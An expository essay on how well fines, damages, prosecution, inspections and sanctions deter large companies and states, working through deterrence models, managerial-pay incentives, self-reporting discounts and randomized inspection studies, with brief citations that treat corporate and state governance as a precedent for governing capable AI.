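# How well fines, liability and regulation deter powerful corporations and states

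## What deterrence means for a company or a government

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more from the penalty than it would gain from the act. Legislators rely on it to control companies as well as individuals, and governments rely on it against one another. The usual means are fines, damages, prosecution, inspection and economic sanctions. The enforcer is whoever detects the violation and imposes the penalty, whether a regulator, a prosecutor, a court, a private plaintiff or another state. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about how well deterrence works on organisations, and whether a penalty deters less as the target becomes more powerful relative to the enforcer.

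### Why firms and states are a hard test

A large firm's advantage over a person comes partly from the number of people it can put to work. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* rates firms above any individual on mental work that can be split into many parallel pieces, but anywhere from below human level to the level of a very able person on work that can't. For example, a bank can divide a search through a million emails among two hundred lawyers, but assigning that many to one closing argument won't make it two hundred times better.

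Money and time matter at least as much in a dispute with an enforcer. In 1978 US prosecutors indicted the major forest-products companies for fixing the price of corrugated containers, and private suits followed. Most of the defendants settled, for an estimated total of $310 million, but two of the largest, The Continental Group and Mead, pleaded not guilty and were acquitted. In *No Soul to Damn*, an article on how to punish companies, Coffee (1981) raised the possibility that only the largest defendants could afford a long fight while facing a ruinous liability. A firm also outlives the people in it, so it can wait for a prosecutor's term to end or the government to change.

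States have all of this, plus armed force and the power to make law. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* describes them as uniting many different intelligences to reach superhuman goals. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) give one reason why societies use public officials rather than private parties to enforce rules. An enforcer may need force to gather information and capture violators, and states usually don't want private parties to use it. This creates a problem for deterrence when the violator is a government, because the party that needs restraining is the one with the force.

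Courts and legislatures have dealt with powerful companies and governments for centuries. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) calls the law's record "to put it diplomatically, mixed". Like several other writers, he treats it as a precedent for governing highly capable AI agents. The record is worth studying because it contains many attempts by a weaker party to make a stronger one follow a rule by threatening it with losses.

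### The basic condition

If punishment were certain, the arithmetic would be short. An actor would commit a harmful act only when the gain exceeded the fine, which is where Polinsky and Shavell begin. Punishment is seldom certain, so what counts is the expected penalty: the probability that the enforcer catches and punishes the actor, multiplied by the size of the penalty. A penalty deters when

probability of punishment × size of penalty > gain from the act.

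If a firm stands to gain $1 million from a violation and faces a 25% chance of punishment, a $2 million fine won't deter it, because the expected penalty is only $500,000. At $4 million the expected penalty equals the gain, so only a larger fine deters. (The gain, the odds and the $4 million are from Coffee, 1981.) The size of a fine is therefore a poor guide on its own to how well it deters, since a modest fine that nearly every offender pays can deter better than an enormous one that hardly any offender pays.

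Polinsky and Shavell trace this idea of deterrence to Montesquieu, Beccaria and above all Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Economists then mostly neglected it until Gary Becker formalized it in 1968. In its simple form, it assumes that the actor knows the odds of being caught and weighs them calmly. Coffee doubted both assumptions for business managers. He argued that nobody has even a rough estimate of how often white-collar offenders get caught, so much depends on a manager's taste for risk. A cautious manager will avoid a small chance of ruin that a bolder one would accept. The penalty is also limited by what the firm can pay, a constraint that economists have since modelled in detail.

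### The instruments

Coffee (2022) writes in *Crime and the Corporation* that after a large corporate scandal in the United States, state and federal regulators descend "like a posse" and often reach one collective settlement. He adds that the public often has little sense of whether the case was civil or criminal. Civil and criminal actions still differ in who can bring them and what penalties they carry.

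Regulators impose administrative fines, which American lawyers usually call civil penalties. The target risks losing money and, when the fine is announced, some of its reputation. These fines have grown very large. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, fined Facebook $5 billion. Its previous record was a $22.5 million fine against Google.

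A court awards civil damages, or the parties agree on them in a settlement before it rules. The plaintiff may be one injured person, a class of thousands suing together, or a government. Private suits work well where victims know who harmed them, as the victim of a broken contract does, and Polinsky and Shavell think this may explain why contract law relies on them. Victims of corporate offences often don't know they have been harmed. A customer of a price-fixing cartel, for example, may never learn that she overpaid and so never sue. When claims succeed, the sums can exceed any regulator's fine. In 2022, Coffee gave the example of a pending settlement of about $26 billion with three opioid distributors and Johnson & Johnson. He counts it as a class action, although the claimants were US states.

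A company is convicted of a crime if prosecutors charge it and it pleads guilty or loses at trial. The sentence is mostly a fine, often smaller than the civil penalties for the same conduct. A conviction also brings public condemnation. In *Branding Corporate Criminals*, Thomas and Diamantis (2024) argue that this condemnation should separate contemptible practices from merely sharp ones, and so deter firms that value their reputation. They think it falls far short because it doesn't reach the public. Prosecutors also often resolve cases without a conviction. Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), the prosecutor files charges and then drops them if the company pays and meets conditions for a set period. Under a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), the prosecutor agrees not to pursue charges on similar terms.

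After a conviction, the agency that licensed a firm can withdraw its licence, which threatens the business itself, and government departments can refuse to buy from it. The standard example of this threat is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction. Critics of corporate prosecution cite the case for its collateral harm, the damage that punishing an organisation does to innocent people such as employees and customers. Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, dispute the common assumption that so drastic a threat deters well.

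Inspectors and tax auditors affect the probability of punishment rather than its severity. That probability depends on how much a government spends on finding violators and proving its case. The other instruments depend on inspection. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) distinguishes two ways law deters, by sanctions and by expressing condemnation, and concludes that neither works unless governments reliably detect and sanction most offenders.

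Prosecutors and regulators can also pursue managers personally, and a manager can go to prison. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, considers managers prime targets because of their leverage over employees, even when they commit no crime themselves. But managers' guilt can be hard to prove. Coffee (2022) imagines a junior manager who bribes foreign officials while senior managers half know and never encourage it. A prosecutor is unlikely to convict any of the senior managers, and it is rational for them not to ask questions. Arlen (2022), in *Countering Capture*, argues that deterrence requires both company and individual liability. The company must not profit from its employees' offences, and it needs a reason to report them and hand over evidence of who was responsible.

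Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that one or more states impose to change another's conduct. The target state risks lost exports, frozen assets and closed borders. Companies carry out most trade and payments, so a government enforces its sanctions partly by punishing those that breach them. The French bank BNP Paribas had to pay $8.9 billion for breaching US sanctions, about $4 billion of it as a criminal fine and the rest to various regulators.

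### Why an organisation does not respond as a person does

*The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* concludes that companies are less sensitive to legal threats than the classic deterrence model implies. The paper also sets out why a company should, in theory, be easier to deter than a burglar. A company exists to make money, it keeps accounts, and its executives have status and income to lose.

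Nobody can jail a company, which leaves money and reputation as the main things to threaten. Baron Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, supposedly complained that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". A court can still threaten a penniless person with prison, but it has much less to threaten a company with if the company is judgment-proof, meaning that its reachable assets are smaller than the harm it did. Some scholars think lawyers have given up too quickly on restraining companies. *Corporate Incapacitation* (2019) welcomes an argument by the law professor W. Robert Thomas that criminal law should look for ways to incapacitate companies as well as fine them. American courts had already begun to put companies on probation by 1981.

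A second difficulty is that the manager who chose to break the law may bear none of the cost of the fine. In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee traced who does. Shareholders lose first, then bondholders and other creditors. Low-ranking employees lose their jobs if the fine is heavy enough, and customers may pay higher prices where competition is weak. Head office sets profit targets but leaves divisions to decide how to meet them. In Coffee's example, a violation carries a 40% risk of detection, which is too high to attract the company. A middle manager who faces a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a profit target may commit it anyway, because the dismissal would fall on him and the conviction mainly on the firm.

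Economists answer that a company facing a large enough penalty has good reason to watch its own staff and punish offenders itself, which would realign the manager's incentives with the firm's. Coffee replied that staff can hide some misconduct from their employer too, and that a firm won't watch closely if its own expected penalty is low. He also conceded that he had deliberately exaggerated his portrait and that it fits badly run firms best. Shareholders haven't disciplined managers either, although institutions such as index funds and pension funds now hold over 70% of the stock of large US companies and so have the votes to do it. State Street, one of the three biggest asset managers, owned about 10,000 different stocks in 2021, so a fine on any one of those companies hardly affects it.

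The gap between those who decide and those who pay is even wider in a government than in a company. Taxpayers fund the damages, while the officials responsible answer mainly to voters and superiors. Often the government pays no damages at all. Rosenthal notes in *Defending Qualified Immunity* that, in the United States, sovereign immunity protects the federal government and the Constitution's Eleventh Amendment bars damages suits against state governments.

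The last difference is that a large organisation can influence the officials who enforce the law against it. Arlen describes how large companies can press Congress and the White House to weaken enforcement through the choice of agency heads and agency budgets. Scholars call it regulatory capture when such influence steers a regulator towards the industry's interest and away from the public's. Pressure can reach judges as well. Coffee described a hypothetical court about to impose a $25 million fine when the company warns that plants may close, and many letters arrive from unions, newspapers and members of Congress. He pointed to administrative cases that had gone much the same way. Sometimes a company's size alone protects it. In *The Prosecutor's Role Has Been Minimized*, a getAbstract interview, Coffee attributed the lack of prison terms for executives after the 2008 financial crisis mainly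 to a "logistical mismatch" between federal prosecutors and huge, decentralised banks. A state can go further than any company and change the law it has broken.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about punishing the powerful tend to conflate three questions: whether penalties change behaviour at all, whether they are large enough, and whether they deter less as the target's power grows. A fine could cut violations by a tenth and still be too small to make most of them unprofitable. Fines could also be too small for firms of every size, in which case the firms' power would not be the cause.

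Field experiments are the best way to find out whether penalties change behaviour. An agency chooses at random which firms to inspect or warn, and researchers compare them with the rest. This is feasible with thousands of small businesses or taxpayers but not with a handful of global banks, so a clear result about ordinary firms may not apply to the largest ones.

To judge whether penalties are large enough, one needs to know the penalty, the gain from the misconduct and the chance of detection. Economic models can work out the penalty that a given gain and chance of detection would require, and penalty records show what companies actually paid. But the actual gains and chances of detection are mostly unknown, and Coffee (2022) considered the full calculation almost impossible in practice. The law professors Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin point out in their Regulatory Review essay, *Is Corporate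 Criminal Punishment Just Another Cost of Doing Business?*, that the US government collects no data on the level of corporate crime. They had to use stand-ins such as consumer complaints and whistleblower tips, which can rise because misconduct has increased or because people have become more willing to report it.

Measuring the effect of power on deterrence means comparing similar offences by targets of different strength, or one target facing enforcers of different strength. Prosecution files can show whether large companies got easier terms, and occasionally why. Studies of regulators test whether officials' decisions follow the industry's wishes. Cross-border disputes show what happens when a company can move its assets or ask its home government for help. Court judgments and economic sanctions against states are the extreme case, since there may be no enforcer stronger than the state.

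None of these cases is randomly assigned, and many suffer from a selection effect, a bias that arises because the cases researchers can observe differ from those they can't. For example, a government that backs down when another state threatens sanctions never appears on a list of sanctions imposed. The list therefore overrepresents governments that had already decided to hold out, which makes sanctions look weaker than they are.

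## When a fine deters: the economic models

In the economic models, a potential offender compares options and picks the best one. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of his 1968 article) assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected benefit than any other use of the same time and resources. In this model, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker asked how much a society should spend on enforcement, which he conceded was equivalent to the stranger question of how many offences it should permit. The best number of offences is seldom zero, because police and courts cost money, and convicting a larger share of offenders costs more.

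Polinsky and Shavell derive a rule for setting fines from this approach. Call the offender's gain g, the harm to others h, the probability of punishment p and the fine f. An offender who is indifferent to risk goes ahead only if g is greater than p × f. If society counts the offender's gain as a benefit, it wants the act to go ahead only if g is greater than h. The two conditions match when the expected penalty equals the harm, so the best fine is

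f = h / p.

Some harmful acts still occur under this rule. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it to a waste site. If hauling would cost more than the damage from the pollution, the firm pollutes and pays, and they regard that as the right outcome. Few people would accept the same reasoning for fraud or price-fixing. If a legislature wants to stop an offence altogether, the fine has to leave the offender with nothing to gain, which requires at least

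f = g / p.

When an offence causes more harm than the offender gains, a fine based on harm is large enough to deter it, as is a fine based on gain. Both formulas divide by the chance of detection, so the fine rises as that chance falls.

The fine needed to deter a company can soon become very large. Suppose a company earns an extra 2% of its annual turnover each year for six years by fixing prices. Its total gain is 12% of one year's turnover. If it has a one-in-three chance of being caught, the fine must be three times the gain, or 36% of annual turnover. EU competition law caps fines at 10% of annual turnover, which makes the expected penalty about 3.3%, little more than a quarter of the gain. Even if detection were certain, the capped fine would be less than the gain. With a one-in-three chance of detection, it deters only schemes that last less than about 20 months. Customers who discover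 the scheme can close part of the gap by suing for damages.

Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the fine (p × f), so an enforcer could save money by inspecting less and fining more. Polinsky and Shavell prove that, for offenders who are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy combines the highest fine the offender can pay with a low chance of detection. Many scholars have called this unrealistic, partly because the size of the fine can affect the chance of having to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell note that a severe penalty may make juries less willing to convict (citing Andreoni 1991) and may lead offenders to work harder to avoid detection (citing Malik 1990). A large company can spend far more on concealment than a burglar can, so a higher fine may reduce the odds of catching it.

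Polinsky and Shavell still thought fines on companies were too low in practice. They called fines for corporate health and safety violations "frequently minuscule" compared with the companies' assets. They also cited an estimate by Cohen (1989) that monetary sanctions on companies averaged 33% of the harm done, although Cohen left out restitution, civil penalties and private suits.

### When the offender cannot pay

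An enforcer can't collect more than the offender has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit changes behaviour. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose only the $100 million, and may then spend too little on the plant's safety.

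In Shavell's model, a potential injurer chooses how much care to take. Let x be the cost of care, q(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises

x + q(x) × L.

Suppose the injurer's assets, y, are smaller than L. If it is indifferent to risk and must pay for any accident it causes, it minimises x + q(x) × y instead. Each extra dollar of care saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer takes too little. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes the injurer pay only if it failed to take proper care. Proper care then removes the injurer's whole liability, rather than just making an accident less likely. Shavell shows that under this rule, some injurers who couldn't pay for the full loss will still take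 proper care.

An injurer with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium would cover the $70,000 that he could never lose. A government can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that such requirements can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out people with few assets whose activity is worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. Otherwise it can weaken the customer's reason to take care.

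A regulator can also fine a dangerous act without waiting for an accident. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A fine imposed only for spills would have to be $10 million, which the firm may not have, while a fine for using the tank would need to be only $1 million. This works only if the regulator can find the tank and estimate the risk.

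Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate injurers who aren't caught from those who can't pay, which earlier writers had often treated as one problem. A bigger fine can compensate for a low chance of detection but has no effect on an offender who already can't pay. The two problems can also combine. The price-fixing company above could hand back its gain of 12% of turnover, but if its reachable assets are worth only 25% of turnover, it can't pay the 36% fine that deterrence requires and is therefore judgment-proof.

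An offender is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay the fine. For a given harm, a larger company is therefore easier to deter than a smaller one, unless it has shielded its assets through subsidiaries or bankruptcy.

### Why size alone does not weaken a fine

The law can also set fines as a share of turnover. If the price-fixing company were ten times as large, its gain from the same 2% and a fine of 36% of turnover would both be ten times as large, so the ratio between them would not change. If penalties do lose force as companies grow more powerful, the reason must be something other than turnover.

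A larger company may be better able to hide its conduct. If the odds of catching it fall from one in three to one in twelve, the necessary fine rises from 36% to 144% of annual turnover. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (2025, revised May 2026), note that a large, complex and well-funded company can also make a case too costly for a government with fewer resources. They add that officials may hold back for fear of collateral harm, and that political forces may protect companies considered important. Harrison (2025), in *When “Good” Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior*, an article about their work, writes that governments are reluctant to punish a source of national pride such as Boeing or Volkswagen. A company with political allies can also retaliate, for example by lobbying to cut the enforcer's budget.

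Several of these pressures affect whether the enforcer wants to punish at all. Polinsky and Shavell's basic model leaves this question out. It assumes that the enforcer chooses a fine and a level of detection in advance and then applies them, and that collecting the fine costs society nothing. Real enforcers usually decide after the offence, when punishing may do them more harm than good.

In an invented two-stage example, a firm first decides whether to break a rule and gain $12 million. The enforcer, which is certain to find out, then decides whether to impose a $36 million fine. Suppose the enforcer values a successful punishment at $10 million, because it compensates victims and warns other firms. The case would cost $3 million to litigate and do $4 million of collateral harm to employees and customers. Punishing would leave the enforcer $3 million better off, so it would impose the fine.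 The firm can foresee this, so it obeys rather than gain $12 million and lose $36 million.

Now suppose the firm is the main employer in its region and the same fine would do $9 million of collateral harm. Punishing would leave the enforcer $2 million worse off, so it declines. The firm foresees this too and breaks the rule. The fine and the certainty of detection haven't changed, but the threat no longer deters because the firm doesn't believe it. Doubling the fine in the statute wouldn't help, and it might make the enforcer still more reluctant because a larger fine could do more collateral harm.

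The example is deliberately simplified. An actual enforcer would probably seek a smaller fine before giving up, though the firm still doesn't lose if that fine is $12 million or less. An enforcer that deals with many firms may also accept a loss on one case to keep its threats credible with the others. Private plaintiffs, who needn't care about the firm's employees, may sue whatever the enforcer does. The enforcer's threat is weak because punishing the firm would do harm, and that harm doesn't always increase with a firm's size. A small firm that is a country's only supplier of some medicine could be harder to punish than a large retailer.

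One remedy is to reduce the collateral harm that punishment causes. Admati and colleagues mention a proposal by Atkinson to make companies pay fines by issuing new shares. This would dilute the existing shareholders without draining cash from the business, so employees and customers would have less to fear. In the example, the enforcer would then be willing to act again.

### How a company can respond through managers' pay

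So far the firm has been a single decision-maker. Admati and colleagues model what happens when shareholders set a manager's pay and can change it after the government introduces a fine. The manager divides effort between a beneficial activity and a harmful one. Their levels, b and m (for misconduct), can add up to at most 1. In the paper's running example, the company's profit is

profit = 4√b + 3√m − fine.

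The square roots mean that each extra unit of an activity earns less than the one before. Misconduct costs the rest of society 15√m, five times what it earns the company. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from data on actual companies.

The manager dislikes effort, which costs 0.01 per unit of activity, and would do nothing on a salary alone, so shareholders add a share of profit. They can't openly reward misconduct in the contract, because no court would enforce it, but the share rewards misconduct anyway because it covers profit from both activities.

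Without a fine, profit is highest when misconduct is 3² / (4² + 3²) = 0.36 and the beneficial activity takes up the remaining 0.64. Paying the manager 0.4% of profit is enough to make them choose those levels. The misconduct earns the company 1.80 and causes harm of 15 × √0.36 = 9.00.

The government then introduces a variable fine, which grows with the profit from misconduct. At a rate of 0.4, the fine reduces what the company keeps from 3√m to 2.6√m. The paper compares the following cases.

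| Case | Manager's share | Beneficial activity | Misconduct | Profit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0.40% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Fine of 0.4, same share | 0.40% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 4.53 | 7.65 |
| Fine of 0.4, higher share | 0.42% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4.77 | 8.17 |
| Misconduct unprofitable | 0.50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

If pay stays the same, harm falls from 9.00 to 7.65. (The second row seems to contain a small error, since the paper's formula gives misconduct of 0.27 and harm of 7.80.) But the fine also reduces what the manager earns from working, and total activity drops to about nine-tenths of its maximum. Shareholders therefore raise the manager's share to 0.42%. The manager returns to full effort and puts some of the extra effort into misconduct, so harm rises to 8.17. The raise cancels between 30% and 40% of the reduction in harm, depending on which figure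 for the second row is correct.

The shareholders in this case raise pay to get more effort, not to defeat the law, and some of that effort benefits society. In the paper's example, the beneficial activity is worth 6√b to society, so by the paper's formula the raise adds about 0.23 of benefit and about 0.37 of harm. Society ends up slightly worse off than if pay had stayed the same, but much better off than with no fine.

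A bigger fine also still works after pay adjusts. At a rate of 2, misconduct falls to 0.06 and harm to about 3.6. At a rate of 3, the government takes everything the company earns from misconduct, and misconduct stops. This follows the rule f = g / p with certain detection, which the paper assumes here. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the rate would have to be 9.

### When a stricter rule does more harm

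Suppose the company pays a fixed fine of 0.25 if its misconduct exceeds a legal limit, however far it exceeds it. With a limit of 0.20, the company can keep misconduct at 0.20 and earn 4.92, or raise it to 0.36 and earn 5.00 before the fine. Obeying reduces its earnings by 0.08, which is less than the fine, so it obeys.

If the government lowers the limit, obeying becomes more expensive while the fine stays the same. At a limit of 0.05, obeying would cost the company 0.43 in lost profit, so it pays the 0.25 fine and returns to its preferred level of 0.36. The company switches from obeying to paying when the limit falls below about 0.10. Harm is a little under 5 just above that limit and jumps back to 9.00 just below it. Tightening the rule without raising the fine can therefore increase both misconduct and revenue from fines.

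A company that has decided to pay a fixed fine pays nothing extra for further misconduct. Similarly, in Harrington's 2005 model of cartels, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises, a fixed fine alone doesn't change the price that the cartel eventually settles on. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower that price, and they lower it further when detection is more likely.

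If a fine that grows with harm is too small, making misconduct less damaging can increase total harm. In an example from Admati and colleagues, the fine is 15% of the harm, and the company can make its misconduct 20% less damaging at no cost. It does so because it then pays a smaller fine for each unit of misconduct. This makes misconduct more profitable, so the company does more of it, and total harm rises from about 2.8 to 3.4, still far below the 9.00 it causes with no fine. Because misconduct in this example is so much more harmful than profitable, a fine of a quarter of the harm would stop it altogether.

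### Fines on managers

A manager who receives 0.4% of the company's profit bears only that share of a fine on the company but all of a personal fine, so a much smaller personal fine should be enough. In the paper's example, a fixed personal fine of 0.04 for exceeding a limit of 0.05 is twice the manager's normal pay. To make the manager break the limit, shareholders would have to raise the profit share from 0.4% to almost 9.3%. That would cost them 0.44, more than ten times the fine, because the manager would collect the larger share on all of the company's profit. By the paper's test of whether the raise is worthwhile, shareholders would be slightly better off letting the manager obey the limit.

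Shareholders have a cheaper option: they can indemnify the manager by promising to pay the manager's fine. The manager then behaves as if there were no fine. The promise would cost shareholders 0.04 and preserve about 0.43 of profit from the misconduct. Such promises are routine in executives' contracts, and companies often buy insurance for the same purpose. Harrison gives the example of the Californian utility PG&E, which pleaded guilty to more than 80 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its power lines started a wildfire in 2018. A civil suit against its executives and directors ended in a $117 million settlement, and insurers paid all of it.

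Delaware law requires coverage to exclude deliberate crime and fraud, but the exclusion applies only after a final court judgment, and such judgments are rare. Banning indemnification altogether would also remove protection from managers whom the government accuses by mistake. A company can't serve a prison sentence for a manager, and Admati and colleagues suggest that criminal liability for leaders may be the most powerful deterrent. But a senior manager's guilt is difficult to prove.

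### Discounts for companies that cooperate

Enforcers often reduce fines for companies that report their own offences, and the US Justice Department now promises to drop charges against many that do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) found that self-reporting can be beneficial because it may make enforcement cheaper. Admati and colleagues extend their model over many periods to study how self-reporting affects the misconduct itself. In each period, the enforcer has a 40% chance of discovering the misconduct. If it does, the company has to stop and pay a fine on all its past profits from misconduct. The company can instead report itself at the start of any period after the first and pay a reduced fine.

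The discount can end the misconduct sooner, since the company eventually prefers a small but certain fine to the risk of a large one. But it also makes misconduct cheaper, so the company does more of it in each period until it reports. With a fine rate of 2 and a 50% discount, the company's best plan is to stay silent in the second period and report in the third if nobody has caught it by then. In the meantime, it raises misconduct from 0.06 to 0.16 per period.

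The paper's figures for total expected harm show when the second effect wins.

| Fine rate | No discount | 50% discount | 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| 1.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

Discounts increase harm only in the top row, where the fine was already taking two-thirds of the illegal profit. In the other rows they reduce harm by 2% or less. The size of the fine matters far more than the discount. Even a 90% discount on the highest fine leaves less harm than the middle fine with no discount. A discount can also make misconduct profitable when the full fine would have deterred it. This happens at a rate of 3 if the enforcer halves the fine for any company that reports itself. An enforcer that wants to offer discounts therefore needs to start from a higher fine.

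Discounts for compliance programmes, the internal checks that help a company find violations, work in a similar way. In one of the paper's examples, a programme raises the chance of detection from 40% to 60% per period and earns a 40% discount. Misconduct lasts a third less time on average, but expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7. If the government required the programme without offering a discount, harm would fall to 5.1. At half the original fine rate, however, the voluntary programme reduces harm from 13.1 to 10.9, a much larger benefit than self-reporting brings in the table above.

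Both kinds of discount work worst when the opportunity for misconduct comes only once. Early discovery can't stop misconduct that has already ended, so in the model the discount either changes nothing or adds to the harm. Pfleiderer's analogy, in Harrison, is a taxpayer who confesses to cheating and gets a fine smaller than the tax he owed. Such a small fine would bring more cases to light, but it would also lead more people to cheat.

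The model probably undervalues self-reporting in one respect. It gives the enforcer a 40% chance of discovery in every period, so nearly all misconduct comes to light within a few periods. Yet the paper cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever detected. A confession is worth much more to an enforcer that would otherwise never find the offence. But the company also has less reason to confess, so the enforcer would have to offer a larger discount. The paper acknowledges that it also leaves out the money enforcers save on investigations.

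### What the pay model can and cannot establish

Admati and colleagues assume that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable. Their model describes what a profit-maximising company would do under that assumption, so it can't be evidence that enforcement is weak. They defend the assumption with cases such as PG&E, which paid $3.4 million, the legal maximum, for the manslaughter counts. That case shows how low a statutory limit can be, but we can't infer from a few well-known scandals how often misconduct is profitable.

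In the model, a large enough variable fine stops misconduct whatever shareholders do to the manager's pay, so the basic case for fines still holds. Atkinson told Harrison that the researchers "definitely favor having large enough fines that serve as serious deterrents". But the model does challenge the idea that any small step towards tougher enforcement must help. If the government can't make misconduct unprofitable, it matters a good deal whether it raises the fine, lowers the legal limit or offers a discount.

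It is less clear how strongly companies respond in this way. In the paper's model, shareholders know exactly what each activity earns and can adjust the manager's share by hundredths of a percentage point. Real boards set pay for many reasons, and the paper does not test whether they raise managers' profit shares after fines go up. The model also has only one manager, who has no moral objection to the harmful activity, though the authors reply that shareholders could pay a reluctant manager more or hire a less scrupulous one. Indemnification is the more convincing of the two ways to weaken a fine on managers, because it does not require such precise information or pay adjustments and companies are known to use it.

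The model also doesn't show that larger companies are harder to deter. If every profit and fine in the example were ten times as large, the company would choose the same level of misconduct. Power enters the model only through the assumption that fines are too low, which is based on litigation costs, fear of collateral harm, bankruptcy and political protection. In an essay on the paper, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer recommend improving detection in ways that don't require a discount, such as whistleblowers, and finding penalties for decision-makers that shareholders can't easily cancel.

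### Conditional fines

All these fines punish past conduct. Competition authorities often also want to change what a company does next, so they impose behavioural remedies, which are obligations such as giving rivals access to a network or keeping to a price commitment. These remedies have a poor record. *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies* (Kar, Dewald and Noelanders, 2025) describes a European Commission study, published in February 2025, that covered 108 decisions from 2003 to 2022 and examined 12 important cases in depth. The study found that companies formally complied with most remedies, but fewer than half were fully effective in restoring competition (*Fixing the Fix*, Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2025). The less effective remedies were mainly behavioural, while structural ones, such as selling off part of a business, generally worked.

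*Competition Agencies Should Use Conditional Fines to Complement Behavioral Remedies* (Bougette, Marty and Vannuccini, November 2026) proposed adding a fine that takes effect if a behavioural remedy stops working. Their earlier paper, *Competition Law Enforcement in Dynamic Markets* (2023), treated the choice between fines and orders to change conduct as a trade-off and suggested a two-part mechanism for fast-changing markets. A conditional fine keeps an expected penalty in place after the case has closed, so a company that finds a way around its obligations would still risk a fine.

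Jenny (2026), in *The Innovation Clawback*, makes a related proposal for mergers that would reduce competition but that the companies say would help innovation. The authority could approve such a merger and hold the companies to account later if the innovation didn't arrive. Jenny argues that this would discourage exaggerated promises and make authorities less reluctant to approve mergers that might help innovation. It would also shift to the companies part of the risk that honest research fails.

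A conditional fine raises the same question of risk. The EU study found that many remedies failed even though the companies had complied with them, so a fine for failure would sometimes punish a company that had done what it promised. That may be acceptable if the company is better placed than the authority to make the remedy work. But it resembles fining a company for a spill rather than for the condition of its tank, and the fine may have to be large because failure is uncertain and the authority may not notice it.

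The authority must also be willing to impose the fine it threatens. If its decision specifies in advance the size of the fine and the measurable result that triggers it, officials have less room to back down later, and the company has more reason to believe them. If the authority must first prove that the remedy has failed, a wealthy company can contest that finding in court, and the authority must again decide whether the case is worth its cost.

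## Experiments and pooled studies on inspections, fines and publicity

The economic models assume that firms respond to the expected penalty. This is hard to check because inspectors seldom choose workplaces at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, his testimony to the US Congress, Levine (2012) explains how this can mislead researchers. Inspectors often go where someone has complained or been hurt, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, and a careless comparison makes it look as if inspections cause accidents. Injuries also usually fall back after a sudden rise, so if the rise prompts an inspection, the inspector may get credit for a fall that would have happened anyway. An agency can avoid both problems by choosing which workplaces to inspect at random.

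### Safety inspections

California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency hadn't selected. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and their cost fell by 26%. The 95% confidence interval for injuries includes a fall as small as 2%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or credit ratings, and the fall in injuries seemed to last for at least five years.

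The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often order a firm to keep better logs, which can make it look more dangerous after a visit than before. Levine notes that after federal regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

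The US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence only "moderate", though Levine compared the study to a clinical trial. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw but weren't selected, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit the selected firms. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes a hidden difference less likely but doesn't rule one out.

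The federal agency, OSHA, later provided a cleaner test because it used lotteries to choose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the researchers knew which workplaces had entered. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80% of those selected, and the reduction among those inspected was 4%. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

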